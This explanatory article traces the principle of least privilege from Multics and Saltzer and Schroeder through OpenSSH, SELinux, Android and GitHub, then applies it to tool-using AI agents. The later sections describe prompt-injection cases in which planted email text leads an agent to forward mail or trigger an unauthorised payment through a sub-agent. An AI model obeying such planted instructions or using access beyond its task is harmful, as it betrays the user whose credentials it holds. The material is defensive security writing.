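# The principle of least privilege and its application to AI systems

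## What does the principle of least privilege say, and where does it come from?

The principle of least privilege is a rule of computer security that a program or user should have only the privileges its job requires. A privilege is anything that one program or user may do and others may not, such as reading a payroll file, installing software or shutting down a machine. For example, a backup program has to read files and write copies somewhere safe, but it doesn't have to install software, so under the rule it should not be able to.

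*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) listed least privilege among five design principles behind Multics, a large time-sharing computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it in a list of eight, and later writers usually quote that paper's wording. Least privilege is now also common advice for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do next.

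### Computers with many users

A time-sharing computer switches rapidly among many users' programs and keeps their files in a common store. Unless the machine prevents it, one user can get into another's files by mistake or out of curiosity. In 1975 many commercial systems had no such protection. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of IBM's widely used Disk Operating System for the System 370, where a determined user could get at every piece of stored information. At the other extreme, most early commercial time-sharing systems isolated users from one another and offered public libraries that everybody could read.

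Neither arrangement suits an organisation whose staff should do different things with the same data. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on the flights he handles. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

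The harms to prevent were unauthorised reading, unauthorised changes and the blocking of legitimate use. Prevention was complicated because the intruder might well be a legitimate user with an account and a password. Security was also hard to demonstrate, because the designer has to show that he has anticipated every possible threat. In all the penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had written programs that obtained information they had no right to. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder turned to principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

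### From a memorandum to a list of eight

In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a two-page internal memorandum that MIT now has online, Saltzer (1973) credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency, a former member of the MIT research programme that housed the Multics work. At that point, Saltzer was interested in certifying the supervisor, the core program that controls the machine. Someone had to inspect the supervisor to establish that it was correct, and also had to read every other program that could write into its tables.

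The memorandum gives an example of Multics getting this right. The command processor, which interprets what users type, ran outside the innermost protected region, known as ring zero. A reviewer checking how the supervisor allocated processor time therefore did not have to check whether the command processor had tampered with the table of active processes. By contrast, any program inside ring zero that used pointers, which are variables holding memory addresses, could reach any data in the region, so the reviewer had to inspect every such program. Saltzer reported that he had found no serious conflict between the principle and either the system's functions or its other design principles, and that most violations came from short-term programming convenience. That was an early judgement about a single system, and his paper of the following year gives some reason to doubt that the principle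 can be followed with so little conflict.

Saltzer (1973) listed nine principles in a draft of *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. By July 1974 he had cut them to five: base protection on permission rather than exclusion, check every access, do not rely on a secret design, give the least privilege, and make the human interface easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight. They brought back simplicity of design, which had dropped out of the draft, and added two new principles, separation of privilege and a warning against mechanisms that all users share.

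The 1974 version of the rule covered every program and every *privileged* user, meaning operators and administrators. The 1975 version also dropped the word "privileged", which extended the rule to all users.

### The reasons for the rule

In Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 version, each program and each user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave three reasons for this.

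Primarily, the principle of least privilege limits the damage from an accident or an error. A program that can write to only one file cannot damage any others, whatever bug it contains. Multics applied the principle even to its own supervisor, which could not overwrite its procedures or execute its data. Saltzer reported that a programming error that sent the supervisor to a wrong address therefore tended to cause an immediate protection violation and did not survive into the delivered system.

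A second reason concerns the ways in which privileged programs can affect one another. Of the roughly 2,000 modules that made up Multics, some 300 sat in the most protected area, and an error in any of these could compromise the whole protection system. Three hundred modules form 44,850 pairs, each of them a possible interaction that somebody might have to rule out. Saltzer thought that restructuring could shrink the code in that area by as much as a factor of ten. If the number of modules fell in proportion, 435 pairs would remain. (The pair counts are simple arithmetic added here for scale; Saltzer counted only modules and lines.)

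The last reason is that designers can use the rule to decide where to put firewalls, here meaning barriers between programs, like the walls that keep a fire in one part of a building. A barrier belongs between two programs if they need access to different things. To find out who misused a privilege, an investigator then has to audit only the few programs on one side of the barrier.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example of the same principle. Under that rule, an officer cleared for secret documents may read only those his duties require. In Multics, a need-to-know list was attached to a file and listed the people who could use it.

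The main reason given for the principle covers accidents and errors but doesn't mention attackers. An accident could affect any of the things a program can access, many of which may be harmless. An attacker who gains control of the program will choose the most dangerous ones. Restricting access helps in both cases, but it helps much less against an attacker if the job requires access to the most dangerous things. Later restatements of the principle often add attacks to accidents and errors without noting the addition, which makes the original claim look broader than it was.

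Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. If a design violates one, the designer should look again and make sure that the trouble is under control or unimportant. Multics, for example, violated one of its own designers' principles. They believed in listing who may use a file rather than who may not, because mistakes in a list of exclusions go unnoticed. But they let a user exclude one named colleague from a file that was open to the rest of a project. Saltzer, who admitted the violation in a footnote, thought it would be too clumsy to make the user type in every other project member's name.

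### Four companion principles

The principle of least privilege specifies how much privilege a program should have, but not how the machine enforces that limit or who sets it. Four of the other principles from 1975 are relevant to those questions.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system denies access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met. Saltzer and Schroeder, who traced the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user soon complains, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, normal use may never reveal the mistake, because normal users don't go looking for access they shouldn't have.

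*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check to save time is risky, because the system may keep allowing access after the owner has withdrawn permission.

*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys instead of one. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, and so does a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people each give the correct command. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Despite the similar name, this rule is independent of least privilege, since an employee with very few privileges may still be able to do something drastic alone.

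*Psychological acceptability* means that protection has to be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine, and that the settings should match the way they already think about what they want to protect. Here the principles conflict. Saltzer counted the complexity of the user interface as one of the two major weaknesses of Multics. Someone creating a new file was supposed to specify which people and projects could use it, in what ways, whether the operators could back it up or print it, and how all this interacted with permissions set higher up in the filing system. Defaults hid most of these choices without making them simpler, and a user who became confused and allowed too much might not find out until it was too late. Under central control, an administrator who had to make every decision became a bottleneck, and users got into the habit of bypassing him. Finer permissions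 require somebody to make more decisions, a drawback that the 1973 memorandum did not mention.

The remaining three principles are economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple), open design (do not depend on secrecy) and least common mechanism (share as little machinery among users as possible). In *Security Design Principles*, Smith (2012) reviewed twelve security textbooks from the preceding decade and found that almost every one recognised least privilege, usually under that name. But he judged that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central part in practice. He thought security people still praised psychological acceptability but mostly ignored it.

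### Permission and authority

A *principal* is the person, program or agent that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. A *permission* allows one particular form of access, such as reading a given file, and writing to that file is a separate permission. A set of privileges is made up of permissions.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, laid out the permissions of a very small system as a grid, of which this is a version:

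| | Password file | Mark's file | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A system can store this information by column or by row. A column is an *access control list*, which belongs to an object and lists who may use it and how. In Multics, which used these lists, the entry `Jones.*.*` on a file's list admitted Jones whatever project he was working on, and `*.Inventory.*` admitted everyone on the inventory project. Storing by row gives each principal a collection of *capability tokens*, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and give the holder access to it.

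Miller and colleagues argued that access control lists and capability tokens differ once the system is running, although many people in the field have treated them as interchangeable. Whoever maintains an access control list has to know every name that might appear on it, so in practice the list names user accounts, and every program a user starts can do everything that user can. A capability token goes to a single running program, so two programs started by the same user can hold different ones. Least privilege applies to programs as well as users, so a system that can only tell users apart cannot fully apply it.

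A program can also cause changes that its own permissions don't allow. Bob, in the grid, has no permission to write to Mark's file. Suppose Carol runs a program that accepts lines of text from other people's programs and adds them to that file. Bob can then alter the file by having his program send a line to Carol's, even though the grid still gives him no permission to write to it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, reserve the word *authority* for everything a program can cause, whether directly through its own permissions or indirectly through other programs that act on its requests. Permissions in Multics were limited in the same way. A user could block the printing process from a file by leaving it off the file's access control list, but, as Saltzer conceded, anyone who could read the file could copy it and print the copy.

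Miller and Shapiro remarked that it is unclear whether the 1975 principle means least permission or least authority, and that the difference between them is enormous. An analyst can read permissions off a list. If they show no path between Bob and the file, Bob has no authority over it. If there is a path, he might have authority, and to find out, the analyst has to know what Carol's program does with the text it receives and what every other program along the way does. Miller defined both terms informally, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

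How a user runs a program also affects how much access it needs. Miller and Shapiro compared two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names and must open the files itself. Because the user could give it any names, it has to be able to open anything the user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command interpreter opens the files and passes them to `cat`, which needs access only to those two files. On the systems of the time, `cat` still ran with all of the user's permissions, but the copy would succeed even if a designer removed its access to everything else.

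### Excess and shortfall

A little notation makes the rule easier to apply. It is an illustration and does not come from Saltzer and Schroeder. Let *t* be a task, *N(t)* the set of permissions that the task needs, and *G* the set that the program holds. Two differences matter:

- the excess, *G* − *N(t)*, is what the program holds and the task does not need;
- the shortfall, *N(t)* − *G*, is what the task needs and the program does not hold.

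Least privilege requires both the shortfall and the excess to be empty, so that *G* = *N(t)*. People notice a shortfall because it stops the work, but an excess can go unnoticed for years because the work continues. The same reasoning supports fail-safe defaults, because a designer who starts from an empty *G* and adds privileges will mostly make errors of shortfall, while one who starts with every privilege and removes some will mostly make errors of excess.

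An office role might cover 40 tasks, each needing 5 permissions. Because the tasks overlap, they need only 60 different permissions in total. An administrator gives the role all 60 so that its holder can do every task. But each task needs only 5 of them, so during any one task the other 55, or about 92%, are excess.

Now the role takes on a forty-first task, which needs two permissions not yet in the set. The total rises to 62, and the excess on each of the original tasks rises from 55 to 57, although those tasks haven't changed. Adding a task can never reduce the total, so the excess tends to grow as the role widens. Granting permissions task by task, five at a time, removes the excess entirely, but somebody then has to make 40 decisions instead of one.

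The count is crude because it treats all permissions as equal, when one of the 55 might let its holder delete the company's records and the other 54 might be trivial. It also leaves out authority, since a program with a small *G* can still do a good deal through other programs.

The access a task needs, *N(t)*, depends on how the system is built. Saltzer's list of weaknesses in Multics includes what he called an overprivileged system administrator. The programs that billed users for storage had to be able to read every directory in the system because the usage figures were kept in the directories. If the designers had put the figures in a separate account file, the programs could have produced the same bills with far less access. The programs had no excess access by the letter of the rule, but Saltzer was right to count them as a weakness.

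### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An engineer can read a billing program's code and write down *N(t)* before the program runs. This is harder with an *AI agent*. Such an agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, that developers have connected to tools and credentials and that chooses its own steps towards a goal. If a user asks it to arrange a trip, the model picks which sites to search, which calendar entries to read and what to book.

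A *tool* is a function, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment, that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The model names the tool and gives the details of the call, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can check the call first and refuse to run it, so it is the natural place for complete mediation.

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an agent that summarises a mailbox needs permission to read mail but not to send it. If it can also send mail, a sentence hidden in one incoming message could lead it to forward the other messages to a stranger. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because one party has led it to misuse permissions that another party gave it.

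## How well has ordinary software followed the principle?

Engineers have had about fifty years to apply the principle of least privilege, with uneven results. Some programs with one fixed job, such as the server that handles remote logins, now run most of their code with almost no privileges. Accounts and credentials that serve many jobs usually have far more privileges than any single job needs.

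Much of the effort to apply least privilege in ordinary software has relied on four mechanisms. A program can gain a privilege temporarily. A developer can split a program so that only a small part of it holds privileges. An administrator can impose rules that users cannot relax. A developer can also declare in advance what a program will need.

### Borrowing a privilege for a moment

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, crudely divides users into the superuser, or *root*, and everyone else. Root can do anything on the machine, while other users can do little outside their own files, so even routine jobs can require root's access. Changing your own password, for instance, means altering a file that only root can write to.

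The original Unix solution is the *setuid* bit, a mark on a program file. Normally a program runs with the identity of the person who starts it. If its file has the setuid bit set, it runs with the identity of the file's owner instead. The password-changing program belongs to root and has the bit set, so it runs as root no matter who starts it. It asks for the user's old password, changes that user's entry and exits. The user still has no permission to write to the password file, but she can change her own entry in the ways the program's author chose to allow.

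The `sudo` command lets a user run any command as root if the administrator's rules allow it. The user types `sudo` before the command, and the program checks the rules file and usually asks for the user's own password before running it. The administrator never has to share the root password, and the root privileges last only as long as the command.

Both methods limit how long a program has extra privileges better than they limit what it can do with them. While a setuid program runs as root, it can do everything root can do, so a bug in the code it runs then can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A careful programmer makes the program give up root as soon as it no longer needs it, but an attacker can still exploit bugs in the code that runs as root. The rules for `sudo` can also allow more than the administrator intends. If they let a colleague run a text editor as root, the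 colleague is in effect root, since the editor can open any file.

### Splitting a program in two

Some programs need root for as long as they run. The server for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, has to prove its identity with a secret key at the start of a connection and whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys. It also has to open a terminal for each user. In the older design, a separate process handled each connection and kept root throughout, while reading data that strangers sent over the internet. An error anywhere in that code could let a stranger become root.

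Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described how they divided each of these processes into two. The *monitor* keeps root and leaves the network traffic to the other process, which has almost no privileges. That second process runs under an otherwise unused user identity, with an empty directory in place of the file system. For anything that requires root, it has to send the monitor a request. A login then goes as follows:

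1. The unprivileged process requests some numbers that it needs for agreeing on encryption keys. The monitor reads them from a file and will supply them only once.
2. It requests a signature on a digest of the messages so far, which proves the server's identity to the user's machine. The monitor returns the signature but never the secret key.
3. It passes on the user name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
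4. It passes on the password, and the monitor replies whether the password is right.
5. If the password is right, the unprivileged process hands over its working data and exits. The monitor starts a new process with the identity, and all the privileges, of the user who has just logged in.

The monitor tracks the stage of the login and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage. It shuts down if it receives any other. After the login, the new process can request little more than fresh encryption keys and a terminal. For the terminal, the monitor opens the device itself and passes back a *file descriptor*, a handle that works only for that device. A file descriptor is a capability token, and Provos and colleagues remarked that it is ordinarily the only kind Unix has.

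They then examined five known flaws in OpenSSH or its libraries. Without the split, each could have given an attacker root access.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker gets after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that processes network packets | anyone on the network | control of the unprivileged process |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | anyone on the network | control of the unprivileged process |
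| Error in one of the login methods (challenge-response) | anyone on the network | control of the unprivileged process |
| Off-by-one error in the code for data channels | a user who has logged in | that user's own privileges |
| Error in passing tickets for the Kerberos login system | a user who has logged in | that user's own privileges |

The designers of the split did this analysis themselves, after the fact, which would normally be a reason for caution. But some of the flaws were unknown when they wrote the code, so they can't have designed the split around them. The zlib error was in someone else's library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own source would not have revealed it.

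Provos and colleagues changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. The time for a login with compression rose only from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. About two-thirds of the code, counting libraries, now ran without special privileges. From this they estimated that two-thirds of newly found errors would not give an attacker extra privileges, assuming errors are spread fairly evenly throughout the code. They called this a "back of the envelope" analysis, and the five flaws are better evidence.

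An attacker who controls the unprivileged process can still open network connections, use up the machine's memory and processor time, and send malformed requests to the monitor to look for errors in it. An attacker who has logged in can do everything the user can. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that even a program with the least possible privilege gives an attacker the privileges the program needs to operate. OpenSSH's documentation now describes the split as mandatory.

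### Rules that users cannot relax

On an ordinary Unix system, the owner of a file decides who may use it, and the programs she runs inherit all her access. In a short history of access control, Jaeger (2024) wrote that commercial systems with owner-set permissions could not reliably prevent internet worms, programs that spread by breaking into one machine after another. By then, researchers had advocated limiting each process to the permissions its function requires, so that a process taken over by a worm might be unable to do much harm.

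Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) does this with *mandatory access control*, meaning a policy that the owner of a file cannot override. Every process and every file carries a label, and the policy lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another. A rule for a web server might read:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file read;`

This rule lets processes with the web-server label read files with the web-content label. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the ordinary permissions first and then looks for a matching rule in the policy. If there isn't one, it refuses access, even when the process runs as root. An attacker who takes over the web server therefore can't read the password file unless some rule allows web servers to read it.

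Most of the work is writing the rules. Whoever writes a policy has to know every file, network port and other program that the server uses, including those it uses only once a year. They can run the server, log the requests that are refused and add a rule for each one that looks legitimate. But the policy is then based on what the server did during the test, which may be more or less than its job requires.

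Programs often ask for more access than they need. *The Myth of Least Privilege (or why we love equivalence classes)* (2006) pointed to the `dontaudit` rules in the SELinux policy as evidence. These rules stop the system from logging certain refused requests. Many of the programs that make these requests work perfectly well when the kernel refuses them, so their developers had made them ask for access they did not need.

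Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux that Red Hat sponsored, tried fine-grained rules on general-purpose machines. *The Slow Evolution of Permissions Improvements* (Seltzer, 2006) reports that locking the system down as security experts advocated made it too complex to be practical and broke too many things on real configurations. Later releases relaxed the policy, confining selected system services but not most of the programs that users start themselves.

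### Permissions declared in advance

Phone apps come from so many developers that no administrator could write a policy for each one. Android instead requires developers to list the permissions their app needs. In early versions, the user saw this list during installation and could either accept all of it or cancel. Later versions ask for permissions while the app runs. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions in three classes. *Normal* permissions protect functions that could annoy the user but not harm her, such as changing the wallpaper. *Dangerous* permissions cover spending money or reading private data. The manufacturer in effect keeps the third class, *signature* and *system* permissions, for the apps it installs itself.

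Cloud computing services control access with roles, which are named sets of permissions, such as reading one storage area or deleting a database. A company that rents computers and storage creates an identity for each employee or program and attaches roles to it. The company can write its own roles or use the provider's ready-made ones, which tend to be broad because they have to suit many customers.

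GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has a similar arrangement for *workflows*, which are files of instructions that GitHub carries out automatically, for example to run tests whenever somebody proposes a change. Each run receives a temporary credential for the project's code repository, and the workflow's author can limit what that credential allows by adding a `permissions` field to the file.

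### How much excess the studies found

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) measured how many apps requested permissions they could not use. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements for only 78 of the functions that apps can call, so the researchers modified Android to record every permission check and ran thousands of functions with test inputs. They found 1,259 that required a permission. They then built Stowaway, a tool that works out which functions an app's code can call and compares the permissions those functions need with those the app requests.

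Researchers ran Stowaway, a tool that detects unnecessary permissions, on 940 Android apps, most of them among the most popular in the Android Market in October 2010. To check the tool, they inspected 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in these apps, but 3 were actually necessary, an error rate of 7%. It classified 323 of the other 900 apps (36%) as over-privileged. For the 795 apps whose function calls it could resolve completely, the share was 33%, or about 30% after correcting for false alarms.

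Most over-privileged apps in that group had few unnecessary permissions; 56% had one, and 94% had four or fewer. Many of the errors came from confusion. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which already has that permission. Other developers had copied bad advice from message boards or forgotten to remove a permission they had used for testing. These findings support Felt and colleagues' conclusion that developers were trying to follow least privilege.

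However, their method defines an app's job by what its code does. If a phone torch app also uploads the user's contacts, it uses its permission to read them, so Stowaway would not flag the permission, even though a torch doesn't need anyone's contacts. The study measured developers' mistakes and could not have detected an app that deliberately did more than its users wanted.

The figure for GitHub looks far worse. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged. That is the share of workflows without a `permissions` field, which at the time could by default read and write the repository's contents. Only about 900 workflows had the field, and 62% of those limited the workflow to reading.

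Koishybayev and colleagues reasoned that a system for testing and publishing code seldom needs to change the code, so they counted the default as excessive without checking what each workflow did. That assumption is risky for their sample. They found repositories by searching for events created by GitHub's automation account, which excluded repositories whose workflows neither updated anything nor used GitHub's programming interface. They acknowledged that many workflows in the sample were expected to change the repository. Some of the 99.8% must therefore have needed write access, and the study doesn't show how many.

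The default matters a great deal. GitLab, GitHub's competitor, gave workflows no write access unless a developer supplied an extra key. On GitHub, developers doing similar work started with write access, and almost none of them gave it up. Sometimes they had no narrower option. Outside testing services such as Travis CI requested read-only access from other code-hosting sites, but on GitHub the only suitable credential gave them full access to all of a user's repositories, public and private.

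The excess access was also dangerous, because 99.7% of the repositories used modules from outside their own project. Koishybayev and colleagues built a module that used a workflow's write access to add a new workflow to the repository. They recommended read-only access by default. Orca Security, a company that sells cloud security software, says that many repositories, especially older ones, still have broad defaults.

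The count also depends on which scanner is used. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared automatic scanners on 596 workflows and found that they interpreted security weaknesses differently and reported very different results.

A commonly cited figure is that cloud identities use only 1% of the permissions they hold. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites it, along with the GitHub figure, as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege, and attributes it to "one vendor's multi-cloud analysis". The vendor is Microsoft, which published the figure in a March 2023 blog post about new features of its identity-management products, and so had a commercial interest in reporting a large share of unused permissions.

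Even if the count is accurate, it measures which permissions are used, not which are needed. An engineer may need permission to restore a database from backup even if she uses it only once in three years. Large cloud services also define thousands of permissions, many for products that a given customer never uses, so one broad role can lower the average considerably. The 1% figure is good evidence that roles are broad, but it doesn't show that a company could remove the other 99% without trouble. It also isn't comparable to the Android result, which is the share of apps with any excess permissions and so includes an app with nineteen useful permissions and one useless one.

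### Why the excess persists

Work stops when a permission is missing but not when one is unused. In the Android study, documentation covered only 78 of 1,259 functions, so a developer whose app failed could only guess, and adding one permission too many had no visible drawback. In *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, Stevens, Ganz and colleagues describe security policies as notoriously difficult to specify correctly and report that programmers often ask about them in online forums. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar point about organisations, where excess permissions persist because the people who hold them mostly never use them.

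A platform's rules can also encourage developers to request more permissions than they need. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested additional permissions, so a developer could avoid this by requesting everything at the start. Felt and colleagues suggested this as a possible motive but did not measure how many developers acted on it.

Somebody then has to maintain the policy. A new version of a program may open a new file or contact a new server. If a tight policy blocks this, the program breaks, and whoever wrote the policy gets complaints that a looser one would have avoided. Removing an old permission is even harder. Often nobody remembers why anyone granted it, and the only sure test is to remove it and wait, perhaps until the end of the financial year, to see whether anything fails.

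The principle is hard to apply to people because their tasks change faster than an administrator can follow. An accountant may go from invoices to payroll and back several times in a morning, and only she knows when. Her employer can't issue new permissions each time, so it gives her a role that covers everything she might do. In the slides *Perspectives on security*, Lampson (2015), a computer scientist who has worked on the subject since the 1960s, credits groups and roles with making policy manageable. But a role also gives her permissions she doesn't need for the task at hand, as in the example of the 40 office tasks. That excess matters even if she is entirely trustworthy. A book on building secure systems, written by Google staff for a general engineering audience, recommends limiting the privileges even of trusted people, because they too mistype commands and fall for fraudulent emails.

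Lampson (2004) had given a more general explanation a decade earlier, in *Computer Security in the Real World*. He argued that security costs a lot to introduce and is "a nuisance to run", and that people therefore settle for the least protection that has served them so far. Few had suffered serious damage by then, so most saw no need for more. Attacks have become much more costly since 2004, so the last part of this argument is weaker than it was. The rest still seems right, because tight permissions cause some inconvenience every day but help only when something goes wrong.

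### Doubts about finer rules

Lampson thought that simpler setup was the most important step towards better security, though he did not reject least privilege. His view counts against any scheme that requires people to make many more decisions. *The Myth of Least Privilege* came to a related view from experience with SELinux. Its "equivalence classes" group things that a policy treats alike, which keeps the number of rules manageable. According to the post, even a word processor can open a malicious document, so writing careful rules only for programs that use the network is a risky shortcut.

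Schneider (2003), in *Least privilege and more*, questioned whether better enforcement would help as much as its designers hoped. New methods allowed policies to be written for individual applications, but he argued that this flexibility might be hard to exploit in both theory and practice.

Part of the theoretical difficulty is that an access rule covers only a single kind of action, such as a process reading a file, and many sensible requirements don't fit that form. Suppose a program may read a customer database and may use the network, but must not send the database to anyone. Two separate permissions can't express this. A checker with a memory could cut off the network once the program has read the database, but that would also block harmless messages. To block only the leaks, it would have to follow the data through the program. Other requirements, such as that a mail server eventually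 deliver every message, are beyond any checker that works by refusing requests. A program can therefore follow least privilege exactly and still leak data or fail at its job.

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He had written qmail, a widely used mail delivery program, and had offered a security guarantee for it since 1997. He argued that least privilege may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them. He preferred to reduce the number of bugs and the amount of code that users have to trust.

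Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that the principle limits damage, and the OpenSSH flaws show that this can be very useful. An attacker who controls an almost powerless process can do much less harm than one with root. Bernstein is right that reducing privileges doesn't fix flaws, and his objection is stronger for a program like his own, which has to handle the mail an attacker would want to read.

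### Where it worked

Provos and colleagues described separations that predated the one in OpenSSH, in the mail-delivery programs Sendmail and Postfix, a file-transfer server, and a server from which users collect their mail. Each of these programs has a fixed job that a published protocol largely specifies. The developers knew the code, made the division once, and distributed it to everybody who installed the program, so users did not have to write rules or answer questions. The developers could also catch wrongful refusals by the privileged part in their own tests, before these interrupted anybody's work.

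Android did better for a similar reason, since a developer declares permissions for one app whose code they wrote. SELinux also did best with system services, such as a login server, which requests a few things in a known order. It struggled on desktop machines, where nobody can list in advance everything that an accountant, for example, will need to do in a morning. *The Myth of Least Privilege* observed that desktop users do very unexpected things.

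## What is a privilege when the program is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, but the privileges it needs are as hard to list in advance as those of an accountant using a desktop computer. Its user can ask for almost anything its tools allow, and the agent chooses the steps itself.

Suppose a developer has connected an assistant to one person's email and calendar. The user types, "Find Dana's message about the budget meeting and put the meeting in my calendar." The assistant has to search the mailbox, read one message and create one event. Whether it has more privilege than the task requires depends on what counts as a privilege.

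### Where an agent can hold too much

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do and proposes applying least privilege at five levels. The review includes no experiments, so the levels are a checklist rather than a finding, but they reveal excess privileges that a plain list of permissions would hide.

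The *tool inventory* is the list of tools shown to the model. For the budget meeting, the assistant needs three: search mail, read a message and create an event. If the developer has also connected tools for deleting messages and sharing the calendar, the assistant could call those by mistake, or because a message it read contained instructions to do so. The list may also grow without anyone changing the assistant's code. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, so an assistant approved for reading a calendar may later gain a payment tool. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever this happens.

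At the level of *invocation*, least privilege means allowing a tool call only when the current step needs it. The assistant may well need to send mail for other tasks, such as replying to an invitation, so the mail-sending tool belongs on the list. But it has no reason to send anything while it is looking for Dana's message.

The *arguments* are the details of a call, such as the recipient, the file or the amount of money. It may be fine to send a reply to Dana but not to send the same text to a stranger. Credentials often can't express this difference. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user at another, attaches scopes to a credential. A scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

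The level of *data* concerns how much information a tool call returns. A search for "budget" might return the full text of fifty messages when the assistant needs only the senders and subject lines to find the right one. The call was legitimate, but it gave the model forty-nine messages it didn't need. A designer can make the tool return less, or remove sensitive fields before the results reach the model.

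*Delegation* matters when an agent hands part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. The assistant might ask a sub-agent to summarise a long email thread. The sub-agent only needs to read the thread, but if it inherits all of the assistant's privileges, it can also send mail and delete events.

A claim that an agent has least privilege means little unless it specifies the level at which privileges are counted, because an agent can have no excess at one level and a great deal at another. Suppose an email assistant has exactly the three tools its task requires, but can read all 20,000 messages in the mailbox when it needs only one. It has no excess privileges if we count tools, but 19,999 if we count the messages it can read.

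Even an agent that stays within bounds at all five levels may learn too much by combining what it reads. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data to infer a relationship that no single source disclosed. They regard limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems. The problem resembles Schneider's difficulty with access rules, which cover one action at a time.

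### Whose credentials?

The mail server also needs to know who is asking. A developer can give the assistant several kinds of credential, and Surapani and colleagues compare what each one proves:

| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static key (a fixed secret string) | the caller has the key | which agent is calling, for whom and why |
| OAuth token | the user granted this type of access | whether this action belongs to her task |
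| OpenID Connect assertion (a proof of login) | who the user is | whether the agent may act for her |
| Workload identity | which running program is calling | which user and task it is working for |

The server can't tell from any of them that the user asked for *this* event in *this* calendar. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system has to combine several of them, and that the combination still lacks a common vocabulary for describing a task.

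The easiest way to give an assistant access is to let it use the user's login. It then has ambient authority, meaning that all her permissions apply to everything it does, whatever she asked for. The server also records its actions under her name, even those she never saw. If the assistant has its own identity, an administrator can withdraw its access without locking her out, and an investigator can tell its actions from hers.

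Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which valid credentials don't prevent an unauthorised payment. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent then uses a valid credential to make the payment through the payment service. Every component authenticated its caller correctly, but the payment service had no way to detect that a stranger's email had prompted the call, so the agent became a confused deputy.

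Credentials can also outlast their purpose. A token that is valid for a day still works after the assistant has finished a two-minute task. Similarly, a call that made sense as the first step of a job may no longer make sense as the fiftieth.

### Excessive agency

Software developers mostly know these problems as "excessive agency". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions. The definition applies whatever caused the output, such as a prompt injection, a badly written prompt or a poor model, so it covers attacks as well as the accidents that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

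OWASP gives three root causes, which are easy to tell apart in the email assistant:

- Excessive *functionality* means that the assistant has tools it doesn't need. Its developer wanted it to read mail but installed a ready-made mail extension that can also delete.
- Excessive *permissions* means that a tool has too much access to the system behind it. The reading tool might log in to the mail server with an administrator's account, which opens every employee's mailbox.
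- Excessive *autonomy* means that the assistant can take a serious step without anyone's agreement, such as sending a contract to a client before the user has seen it.

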